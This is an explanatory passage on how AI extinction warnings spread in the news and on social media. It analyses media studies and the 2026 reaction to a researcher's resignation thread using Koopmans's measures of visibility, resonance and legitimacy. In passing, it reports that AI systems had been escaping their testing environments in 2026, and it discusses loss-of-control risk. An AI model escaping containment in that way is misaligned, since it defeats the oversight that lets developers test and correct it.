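None of those three executives had signed the call for a pause. The sentence contained no probability, date, accusation or particular remedy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. It was a weak warning in the sense that it committed its signatories to very little. But the omissions allowed more powerful people to sign, and their names were the main news. Executives were saying that the technology their companies sold might wipe out humanity, which combined the news values of power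 elite, surprise and magnitude in one story. The story was also a follow-up, because Hinton had left Google at the beginning of the month to speak freely about the dangers. The sentence was short enough to print in full, and its comparison with nuclear war made it immediately clear how serious the signatories thought the risk was.

Major newspapers and broadcasters in several countries reported the statement within a day, often with the word "extinction" in the headline. The statement proposed almost no remedies, so reporters had less to ask about them than they had in March. People then argued about whether the danger was real and why the executives had signed.

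### How often the news mentions extinction

Allaham and colleagues found that extinction did not dominate news about AI after these two prominent warnings, at least by number of articles. They searched an online news database for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, using 41 terms connected with AI. After limiting the results to national news outlets with a rating for political bias, they could retrieve the text of 42,853 articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised the negative effects. It found 47,731 of these in 16,312 articles from 27 countries and sorted them into categories.

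| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

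Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories of harm, ahead of only environmental harm. An article could fall into more than one category. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles that mentioned some harm, or about 1,180 articles, which is less than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI.

The ranking is less certain than it appears. When Allaham and colleagues compared the model's sorting with that of two human coders, it scored a moderate 0.60 on average, where 1 is perfect. They began with 12 categories but reported only the six in which the model found at least 70% of the cases the humans had found, so existential risk might have ranked lower than fifth among all 12. The researchers also could not retrieve most of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably underrepresented.

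More important, the study counts articles, not their prominence. A front-page report of the Center for AI Safety's statement and a passing mention of killer robots on a technology page would each count once. Extinction warnings could therefore dominate the most prominent coverage while making up a small part of the total, which may be why people who follow the news disagree about how much attention these warnings get. An average over almost three years may also hide bursts of coverage, such as the one in spring 2023. Even so, articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risk by about seven to one, which makes it hard to argue that extinction warnings generally drove present harms out of the news.

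Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9%, and lowest in Africa.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at politics in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It found 36,793 negative effects of AI described in 12,385 articles. The articles came from the same database and years as the 27-country study, so this is not an independent check on that study's result. The classification was much more reliable, with an average score of 0.90, but it used a standard list of seven risks that puts extinction in the same category as ordinary malfunctions. That category appeared in 20% of American articles and 21% of Israeli ones.

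Outlets in different countries emphasised different risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles and 25% of Israeli ones. British and Australian outlets wrote most about malicious use (38% and 39%), which includes disinformation and cyberattacks. Since the same chatbots were available in most of these countries, these differences make it less likely that the news simply reflects the technology.

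The researchers compared 7,893 articles from 69 US outlets by political bias. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of the articles from right-biased outlets and 25% of those from left-biased outlets. The outlets meant different things by discrimination, which helps explain why a concern usually associated with the left appeared more often in right-biased outlets. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage programs that turned down applicants of colour and on Porcha Woodruff, a pregnant woman whom police arrested because facial recognition software misidentified her. Right-biased outlets complained that chatbots favoured the left and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour.

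A similar split appeared in coverage of AI safety. Left-biased outlets tended to write about unreliable systems whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-biased outlets tended to write about catastrophe and loss of control. Only around 460 articles came from right-biased outlets, so a few publications may account for much of the contrast. Still, the contrast suggests that a warning's chances of being covered depend partly on whether it suits the disputes an outlet is already involved in, which is what Harcup and O'Neill mean by a newspaper's agenda.

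### Coverage led by industry and coverage full of alarm

Computer scientists often complain that journalists are obsessed with killer robots, while many media researchers find coverage too friendly to the industry. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, sides mostly with the researchers. In a 2018 British study by the Reuters Institute, which he directed, nearly 60% of articles about AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Research in Canada found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI mainly as an economic subject.

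The 60% figure shows who prompted an article, but an article about a new product can still criticize it. The claim that coverage was uncritical therefore depends more on the studies of its tone. Most of the research Nielsen describes predates ChatGPT.

Ryazanov and colleagues found that the press became much more alarmed after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular, free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. They used software to label each sentence about AI with its semantic frames. A semantic frame is the type of situation that a word calls to mind, which is much smaller than the frames sociologists study. The verb "warn", for instance, implies a speaker and a subject of the warning.

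The share of "warning" frames roughly tripled. The share of articles with any language of danger rose less, from 38% to 45%. To see what had changed, two people read 400 of the sentences with such language, half from each period. By one reader's count, AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other reader's figures were similar. Sentences describing vague or very general threats roughly doubled.

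Much of this was not about extinction. A headline about artists warning against AI-generated images would count as a warning, and Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the shift to specific dangers such as fraud. The Center for AI Safety's statement can't explain much of the rise, because the data end on 31 May 2023, the day after it appeared. The pause letter appeared two months before the data end, so it could have contributed. ChatGPT's launch is the obvious explanation for the sudden increase in the number of articles, though the researchers don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change.

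The contrast with the British study may partly reflect a change in coverage between 2018 and 2023. But coverage can also be both industry-led and alarmed in tone. A product announcement can prompt one article about what the product can do and another about how criminals could use it. Executives can also raise the alarm themselves. A report on the Center for AI Safety's statement, for example, would add to both the industry's share of sources and the number of warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues found that references to leaders, including company executives, and the language of quotation both became more common after ChatGPT.

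The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. All three newspapers compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change and tended to present its impact as unavoidable, even though its direction was uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who oppose the way companies are introducing AI. An extinction warning can also serve those interests if readers conclude that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. The pause letter is a partial exception, since it stated that laboratories could stop.

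The most recent of these data end in October 2024, almost two years before Coxon's post. The share of articles that mention existential risk may well have risen since, because the incidents of 2026 gave extinction warnings a recent event with an identifiable victim, Hugging Face, which they had lacked. But the incidents were also present harms, so a study that sorted articles by type of risk might count many of the articles about them as stories about hacking.

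### When platforms rank the posts

Koopmans wrote in 2004 about a public sphere in which editors decided what most people saw. Coxon's warning reached a vast audience on X before most newspapers had mentioned it, which raises the question of whether Koopmans's theory still applies. Wahlström and Törnberg revise the theory in *Social Media Mechanisms for Right-Wing Political Violence in the 21st Century*. Drawing on anti-immigrant campaigns in Sweden in the 2010s, they argue that discursive opportunities are now "increasingly co-produced". People who receive messages help decide which ones others see by sharing them, commenting on them and writing their own. Social networks also connect local groups that would once have had little contact.

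Editors respond to what readers click and share. Harcup and O'Neill cite research on the five largest newspapers in the Netherlands, which found that readers' clicks affected the selection of news, and an American study of more than 300 editors that reached a similar conclusion. Their revised list of news values includes "shareability". This may not help serious warnings much, since a German study found that online audiences were less interested than journalists in politics and other socially significant subjects. An extinction warning can still spread if it frightens readers enough, but a warning about weak testing procedures probably can't.

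Visibility is also harder to measure on a platform. Every reader of a newspaper sees the same front page, but a social network arranges posts differently for each user, so a warning can be at the top of one person's screen and absent from another's. Measuring its prominence therefore means averaging over millions of people, and usually only the platform has the records to do that.

A more serious difficulty is separating visibility from resonance, the public reaction to a message. When a newspaper printed a warning, readers' letters and officials' replies came afterwards, and an editor decided whether to report them. A ranking algorithm can use likes, replies and reposts within minutes to set how many more people see a post. Visibility and reaction then rise together, and a researcher who compares only their totals can't tell which caused which. Koopmans's theory is circular unless the two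 are measured separately, so someone testing it on posts would have to know how widely the platform displayed each one before anybody reacted.

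## Resonance and the reactions of others

Most people who see a warning do nothing about it in public. Resonance is about the others: a senator who repeats the warning, say, or a professor who writes an article against it. Koopmans calls supportive reactions consonance and hostile ones dissonance. If C is the number of supportive public reactions to a message and D is the number of hostile ones, then:

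**Resonance = C + D**

The letters are this reference's notation, not Koopmans's. A warning that draws 90 supportive reactions and 10 hostile ones has a resonance of 100, as does one with those numbers reversed. Like the visibility score, resonance is a rough measure. It gives a senator's speech the same weight as a stranger's reply on X, and whoever counts the reactions has to decide how to count a reply that agrees with half of the message.

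### How reactions spread a message

Koopmans gave two reasons why reactions matter, the first being that they carry a message to new audiences. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) reports that the country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini covers AI for Fortune, and for the first time in her career an AI warning reached her group chat with reporters who don't write about technology. Few of these people would otherwise have seen a researcher's post on X.

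Journalists also look for people whose statements draw reactions, so someone who has once provoked a response from a minister or a chief executive will find it easier to get coverage again.

Hostile reactions can have both effects, because critics generally have to tell their readers what they are criticizing. Two days after Coxon's post, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the prediction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), and even people who saw only the title learned that someone had made it. The journalist Kat Tenbarge's *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026) linked to the thread it disputed. The news site Zeteo published Paris Marx's sceptical essay, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the day after a supportive one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, so its readers were shown the warning twice. A month later, Michael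 Serazio's column *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) still repeated the phrase in its title, though it treated such warnings as marketing.

People rarely repeat a message exactly. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, which is a claim about what his colleagues think. The headline on Forlini's article presented it as Coxon's own claim. *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*, in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist, changed the deadline to ten years, more than doubling the time left. Marx told his readers they had probably heard that "we might just have 10 years left", which sounds more like a deadline than a risk.

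Some accounts also got facts about Coxon wrong. He had been at Anthropic for four months, but Tenbarge repeated a report that it was about six weeks, while allowing that it might be a few months. Marcus suspected that false accounts of his time there came from an inaccurate AI-written profile.

### Frame resonance

Sociologists also use "resonance" in a different sense. In 1988 David Snow and Robert Benford, who study social movements, wrote about "frame resonance", which is how well a frame fits its audience. A frame resonates if the audience finds it credible, and if it matches their experience and fits the beliefs and stories they already have. Researchers usually have to ask people about this, whereas they can count public reactions directly.

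A message can have either kind of resonance without the other. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational AI, was sentient. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) remembers this as a sizable story. Google and most AI researchers rejected the claim, so it drew much reaction but fit few people's beliefs. The opposite happens when a bank warns its customers that criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice. Customers may find this believable, and some will have had such a call, but hardly anyone responds to the bank in public because there is nothing to argue about.

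The two are still connected. A warning that fits people's experience is easier to endorse, which may increase C. One that offends their beliefs may increase D. A warning that people find plausible but unremarkable may increase neither.

### The replies to Coxon

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Coxon posted a seven-message thread on X. He was 27 and had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which an AI model absorbs vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he added that executives and senior researchers phrased things "to sound sensible" in the press while telling him privately that they were afraid.

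The thread was less bleak than many of the headlines. As translated in *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, an article on the Croatian news site Dalmacija Danas, Coxon was optimistic about cooperation and thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a pace. Mint reports that he also told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what the company might do under more pressure.

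Coxon's claim was about his colleagues' beliefs, so they could confirm it, and Evan Hubinger did so within hours. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his reply: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. He called the danger from current models low, according to *DI tyrėjas*, from the Lithuanian news site Diena.lt.

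This reply is good evidence that senior people at Anthropic hold the belief Coxon described, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since Hubinger gave a personal estimate without a calculation. The reply also changed the message by adding a probability and a later date, and many people repeated Hubinger's version alongside Coxon's.

Other employees joined in. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* reports that the Anthropic researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree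 With Jacob*, points out that Amodei agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had written in an essay the day before that pacing the technology did not mean halting training.

Marcus is even harder to assign to one side. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes a milder comment in which he said Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but had given a "disconcerting (and plausible)" account of the thinking inside two laboratories. In his rebuttal, Marcus called end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies and said the constant focus on them had made matters worse. But he defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that Coxon was in a position to describe what people at the companies believed. A researcher would have to count Marcus under C for the claim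 about colleagues' beliefs and under D for the claim about extinction.

The press was fascinated and irritated. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* compared Coxon's best-known sentence to a campfire ghost story and professed astonishment at the reaction to something that was hardly news. Forlini thought an insider's warning was valuable but complained that Coxon gave no evidence the public or regulators could act on. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he had revealed no specific wrongdoing.

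These complaints are fair if Coxon meant to expose misconduct. They have less force against a warning about where the industry is heading, because such a warning doesn't depend on a secret document. The vagueness probably helped the message spread, much as vagueness had helped the Center for AI Safety's statement attract signatories.

### What the view counts measure

Reports of the thread's view count range from 25 million to 171 million, mostly because the count kept rising and writers copied it at different times.

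The Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* gives both an early figure and the highest one.

| Time of the count | Views | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 90 million | Kleine Zeitung |
| 10 September, early afternoon in New York | More than 100 million | Lichtenberg |
| 10 September, late afternoon in New York | More than 150 million | Forlini |
| 13 September | 169 million | paddo |
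| Mid-September | 171 million | Kleine Zeitung |

The figure of 25 million views would fit the post's first hours. Mint's figure of 125 million falls between the two counts from 10 September, which were less than three hours apart. The post is unlikely to have gained 50 million views in that time, so Lichtenberg's "more than 100 million" was probably already out of date. By the middle of the month, the view count had almost stopped rising.

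The best source is X's own counter, and all of these figures seem to come from it, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the counter is right. paddo's figure is the most useful because it has an exact date, refers to the first post in the thread and includes other measures. Kleine Zeitung's figure is higher, but the newspaper mistakenly describes it as 171 million people rather than views. X counts a view when a logged-in user's screen shows the post, and someone who sees it three times can add three views, so the number of people was certainly smaller.

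Likes and reposts indicate resonance better than views do, although people also repost things to mock them. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one repost for every 1,000 views. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". According to Lichtenberg, his warning got roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, or about one repost for every 200 views.

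Coxon's post had about 170 times as many views as Sharma's but only about 33 times as many reposts. The counts cover different lengths of time and Sharma's are rounded, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain easily. Sharma's post probably reached mostly people who already cared about AI safety, whereas X showed Coxon's to millions who didn't. Comparing views alone therefore exaggerates how much more Coxon's warning resonated.

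### How Coxon became newsworthy

Koopmans's second effect emerged within about a day. Coxon, who had barely appeared in public before, had a Wikipedia article by Wednesday. He gave interviews to Wired, Axios, Time, CBS News and CNN, and later testified to the New York City Council. *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, on the Greek site Newsit, reports that President Trump and China responded within days to the argument Coxon had revived.

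Coxon was still in the news in November, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on developing AI that can build its own successors. Coxon, who was there, told the news agency AFP that it was "insane" for profit-making companies to build this technology. He said Anthropic should refuse to let AI improve itself in this way, and warned of potentially highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027. AFP's article, in The Standard (2026), also repeated the sentence he wrote in September, bringing his original warning to readers again ten weeks later.

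By then journalists and social media users were also paying attention to his money. Coxon had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in the company vested, and Forlini thought this protected him from the criticism that he would profit from its stock-market debut. But he kept his OpenAI shares, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* had reported in September. At Stanford University on 9 November he called them "blood money" and explained why he was keeping them: "I like money, bro." People ridiculed him on social media. A few days later he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations, without naming any.

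The ridicule was hostile, but it is doubtful whether it belongs in D, because it was a reaction to Coxon's shares. Someone could laugh at him and still agree that AI might kill everyone. A careful count would separate reactions to a speaker from reactions to the message. In practice the two affect each other, because a journalist who reports the joke has to explain who Coxon is, and so repeats the warning.

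### Why this resignation and not an earlier one

Geoffrey Hinton had a far stronger claim to attention when he left Google in May 2023, because he was one of the most famous scientists in the field and had worked at the company for about ten years. He told Cade Metz of the *New York Times* that he no longer thought AI more capable than people was decades away. He also worried about job losses and about fake images and text online. The story received worldwide coverage. But Hinton wrote on Twitter the same day that he had not left to criticize Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. Coxon accused two companies of acting irresponsibly, which gave reporters a conflict to cover.

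It is hard to establish whether Coxon's departure resonated more than Hinton's, because Hinton's warning spread mainly through newspapers and television, and no single figure for that coverage can be compared with a view count on X. Hinton was also still receiving attention years later. The comparison is firmer for people who announced their departures on X. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, received 6.1 million views, about one twenty-eighth of Coxon's total.

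Coxon's own explanation, given to Wired, was that it was "basically a question of timing", because AI systems had recently been escaping from their testing environments. Forlini and her editor also pointed to the Hugging Face attack and to public worry about jobs and data centres' electricity use. Their point about public worry is an explanation by frame resonance, since the warning fitted what people were already anxious about.

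Other warnings from 2026 suggest that good timing isn't enough to draw a strong response. In July, after the first reports of the escape, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Lichtenberg counts the letter among the earlier statements that drew a weaker response, even though its signatories were more senior than Coxon and the incident was recent. But more incidents had come to light by September, and Anthropic disclosed another in the same week as Coxon's post.

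Sharma's resignation got about 1 million views in February. That same month, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, got 33 million views on X for an essay warning that AI would replace most office work, according to Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* The public mood can hardly have changed much between the two, so the difference must come from what they wrote, who shared it, how X ranked it, or luck. Shumer's essay also shows that an AI warning could get tens of millions of views before the Hugging Face attack.

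paddo argues that the replies made the difference, because senior employees had usually stayed silent after earlier resignations and this time they agreed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves begin to express it once they see others doing so. This fits Coxon's claim that executives were more frightened in private than in public. But Hubinger replied so early that nearly all the views came afterwards, and nobody can say how many the thread would have received without him. He may also have replied because it was already spreading. Nor was agreement from insiders entirely new, as the heads of three leading companies had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement within a month of Hinton's departure.

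The wording of a warning may matter more than Lichtenberg suggests. He describes Leike's post as nearly identical to Coxon's, but the best-known line in Leike's post was that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Readers need to know something about OpenAI to find that alarming, whereas anyone can understand a claim that the people building AI think it could kill everyone within a few years.

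Coxon also prepared the launch well. He gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and he had revised the thread several times with a friend. He said he had asked only about ten people to share it, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known AI researcher with 50,000 followers, shared it within ten minutes. Supporters of faster AI development took this as proof of an organised campaign. Coxon admitted he had hoped the story would go "a bit" viral. However, a press exclusive and some help from friends are ordinary for anyone who wants to be heard. They can explain how the thread first gained attention, but many warnings with similar help have attracted little.

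One case isn't enough to separate these explanations, because the incidents, the public anxiety, the blunt wording, the launch and the agreement from insiders all coincided within a few days. The July letter and Shumer's essay make it unlikely that recent incidents were either necessary or sufficient to draw a large audience, but they differ from Coxon's thread in too many other ways to test the remaining explanations. The next researcher to resign with a warning won't provide a clean test either, because journalists will already have Coxon as a comparison.

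## Legitimacy and the standing of those who warn

Resonance counts supporters and opponents alike, so it can't show whether a warning is winning people over. For that, Koopmans uses legitimacy, the balance of the public reactions to a message. With C supportive and D hostile reactions, as before, the formula is:

**Legitimacy = (C − D) / (C + D)**

The score runs from −1, when every reaction is hostile, to +1, when every reaction is supportive. A warning with 90 supportive reactions and 10 hostile ones scores (90 − 10)/100, or 0.8. A warning with 500 of each scores 0, although it has ten times the resonance and more than five times as many supportive reactions. Someone who wants to become known might prefer the second result, while someone who wants a committee to adopt her proposal would probably prefer the first.

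If nobody reacts, the formula divides zero by zero and has no result. Yet Koopmans and Muis (2008) write in *The rise of right-wing populist Pim Fortuyn in the Netherlands* that highly legitimate messages may have no resonance at all because they are uncontroversial. The bank's warning about imitated voices, for example, would have no score even if every customer believed it. Their remark makes sense only if legitimacy includes reactions people would have had, which a researcher would need a survey to discover. In their own data, Koopmans and Muis gave a score of 0 to the rare weeks without reactions, so a politician whom everyone ignored got the same score as one who divided the country evenly.

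Like resonance, legitimacy gives equal weight to everyone who reacts to a warning. If nine bloggers endorse a warning and a minister rejects it, the score is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, though the warning may have no chance of becoming policy. If the minister counts as 20 bloggers, the score falls to (9 − 20)/29, or about −0.4. Weighting may be more realistic, but the researcher has to choose the weights, and in this example that choice determines whether the warning looks popular or unpopular.

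Mixed reactions cause a smaller problem. Koopmans and Muis scored each reaction from −1 to +1, with 0 for an ambivalent one, and took the average. If 100 ambivalent people had also responded to the first warning above, its score would be 0.4 instead of 0.8. AI warnings attract many ambivalent reactions, from people who accept the danger but reject the remedy.

### A test in a Dutch election

Pim Fortuyn entered Dutch national politics in August 2001 and campaigned against immigration until his murder in May 2002. His new party won 17% of the vote that month. Koopmans and Muis collected claims by and about him from two national newspapers and compared the visibility, resonance and legitimacy of his message with weekly opinion polls over 38 weeks. All three raised his support. Visibility had its strongest effect after one week, and resonance and legitimacy had theirs after two. Unemployment,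 immigration figures and the attacks of 11 September 2001 had no significant effect.

Criticism from other politicians lowered Fortuyn's legitimacy, which lost him support, but it also added to his resonance, which gained him some.

The study is useful because it measured the three concepts separately and found that each made a difference. But 38 weeks is a short series for a model with seven explanatory variables. If the researchers tested several delays and reported those with the strongest effects, the results are more likely to be due to chance. Campaign events could also have affected both newspaper coverage and the polls. The comparison with AI warnings is limited too, because people can't support a warning by voting for it, as they could with Fortuyn's party.

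### Whether controversy helps

Koopmans conjectured that controversial messages spread best because they provoke argument and also win supporters. People have little to say about a message everyone approves of, and nobody will take up a message everyone rejects, even if they react strongly to it.

The Dutch study found that greater legitimacy helped Fortuyn get more claims into the newspapers. This can still fit the conjecture if most reactions to him were hostile, because a rise in legitimacy would then have moved him towards an even split between supportive and hostile reactions, where a message should do best according to the conjecture. Koopmans and Muis assumed that a new anti-immigration party might need approval more than attention. They cite an account in which Hans Janmaat, an earlier radical-right leader, failed largely because everyone else in public debate treated his message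 as unacceptable.

A proper test would need many messages, including ones that failed, with a record of the first reactions to each and how far it later spread. If the conjecture is right, later spread should increase as legitimacy rises from −1 to about 0, then decrease as it approaches +1. The test would also have to compare messages with equal numbers of early reactions. Otherwise this pattern might appear only because controversial messages provoke more reactions, not because division itself helps them spread. Counting famous AI warnings would not test the conjecture, since nearly all of them were controversial by the time they became famous.

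### Truth, expert agreement, popularity and authority

Legitimacy in Koopmans's sense is different from truth and from several other things it is easily confused with. A false message scores +1 if only people who believe it respond.

Legitimacy also differs from expert agreement. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) reproduces results from a 2023 survey in which about a third of 800 published AI researchers gave human extinction or a similar outcome a probability of at least 10%. An expert who answers a questionnaire but says nothing in public adds nothing to C or D. Popularity differs from legitimacy too, because it includes the views of people who never speak publicly. Koopmans and Muis could ask whether legitimacy affected Fortuyn's popularity only because they measured legitimacy from newspapers and popularity from polls.

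Amenta, Elliott and colleagues write in *Making Good News* that legal authority, the right to make binding decisions, is one reason journalists find officials newsworthy, while campaign groups, which nobody elected, suffer from "legitimacy deficits". Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". The official's position helped make the remark news, but in Koopmans's formula the remark adds 1 to D, just as it would if anyone else had made it.

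### How people who warn gain standing

Amenta and colleagues describe deficits in what this reference calls standing. They examined more than 1,000 newspaper articles about five organisations in the American civil rights movement, and asked which articles took the groups' demands or issues seriously. Most articles about the moderate National Association for the Advancement of Colored People did, but few about the Black Panther Party did. Coverage was more often serious when groups promoted laws or went to court, as ordinary political actors do, or when they used boycotts. The researchers considered petitions and letters too mild to count as assertive action. The AI letters of 2023 got serious coverage anyway, probably because so many of the signatories already had standing from their work.

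Scientists who warn about AI get their standing from their reputation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) observe that acclaimed scientists have brought considerable legitimacy and media attention to extinction warnings. A warning from someone like Hinton or Bengio is some evidence about the risk itself, because few people know more about how neural networks learn. It is weaker evidence about how companies and governments will behave over the next ten years, which also affects whether AI kills people.

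The published research on existential risk from AI is less impressive than the reputations of the people who warn about it. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found many bold claims with little to support them. They searched two databases in September 2024, so their review doesn't cover the incidents of 2026. It also leaves out blogs, books and commentaries, where they acknowledge most of the debate takes place. Their finding is a good reason to ask famous scientists for their arguments, but it doesn't rule out that good arguments exist.

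Employees can learn about unreleased systems, failed tests and incidents before the public does, and their accounts of these are evidence about the risk. When they describe their colleagues' fears, that is mainly evidence that those fears are sincere. Constantin reports that the Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks said more senior employees were generally more concerned. This would be evidence about the risk if they worry because they know more. But Anthropic attracts people who already take the danger seriously, and those people may also be more likely to stay and be promoted.

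A personal sacrifice is evidence only that the person giving the warning is sincere. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This makes it less likely that he was lying, but people have made greater sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, points out that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

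Lists of signatories are harder to interpret. The pause letter of 2023 collected more than 30,000 names, as Bristow and colleagues note, but the list doesn't show how many people read the letter and declined to sign. The survey of researchers is better in this respect because it reports a share of those who answered. Most people give up little by signing, so a signature is fairly weak evidence even that the signatory is sincere. A long list is evidence about the risk only to the extent that the signatories know the subject and formed their opinions independently.

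Official assessments add the authority of governments. The best-known is the International AI Safety Report, which began with an international summit in Britain in 2023. Bengio chairs it, roughly 100 experts contribute, and representatives nominated by about 30 countries advise them. The first full edition, published in January 2025, summarised research on a wide range of dangers. It reported that experts disagreed widely about loss of control, which some considered implausible and others likely.

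Of these five sources of standing, an official assessment offers the most evidence about the risk, because readers can trace its claims to the underlying studies. The governments' support isn't evidence of the risk or of anyone's sincerity. Someone who cites the report to show that extinction is likely has to leave out the disagreement it describes. Still, a person with no reputation can cite it as a document that officials recognise. People can also carry their standing from one arena to another. Bareis and colleagues note that in October 2024 the European Commission made Bengio chair of a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

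### How they lose it

Opponents can undermine the standing of people who warn about AI without discussing the warning, most easily by labeling them. Calling someone a "doomer" attributes their forecast to their personality, so each new warning seems like further evidence of that personality. Bristow and colleagues collected other labels that critics have applied to people worried about uncontrollable AI, including "fearmongering", "pseudo-religious" and "criti-hype", a term for criticism that repeats a company's exaggerated claims about its product. Some people who fear extinction have likewise dismissed concern about bias as a political "pet issue".

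"Science fiction" can also be a dismissal, but it sometimes expresses a real objection. Big Technology uses the term for the percentages that AI employees attach to extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a figure, so a number like 10% makes a guess look like mathematics. The newsletter also calls it unwise to dismiss the fear completely. This seems right, because a risk nobody can calculate may be large or small.

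Associations can damage a warning's credibility as much as labels can. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* describes a report on AI risk by RAND, a research institute close to the US government. The writer found its proposals sensible, but saw that its citations led overwhelmingly to the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, to Yudkowsky, and to institutes connected to them. He distrusted these people's values and reasoning, and complained of "a real garbage-in, garbage-out problem". He accepted that the risks might be real, but said he didn't know whom to trust instead.

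The citations are a good reason to check the arguments that RAND borrowed, but not to reject them unread, since a report on a little-studied subject will cite the same few people repeatedly. Much the same applies to funding. Bristow and colleagues report that critics have complained about conflicts of interest among political advisers who worry about extinction. Finding out who paid for a study doesn't reveal a mistake in it, but a funder who chooses which researchers to support can affect which conclusions become well known, even if every researcher is honest.

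Political sorting, in which opinions on separate questions line up with group membership, may do the most damage to the standing of those who warn. People can then reject a warning because of who else believes it. Bristow and colleagues point to climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic as cases where division weakened the response. They argue that less sorting leaves more "surprising validators", people whose agreement carries weight because their own side would not expect it.

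Legitimacy scores can't show whether opinion on a warning splits along party lines. If 500 Democrats support a warning and 500 Republicans reject it, the score is 0, and it is also 0 if both parties divide evenly. A supporter can persuade members of her own party when both parties are divided, but when the split follows party lines she has to persuade people who regard her as an opponent.

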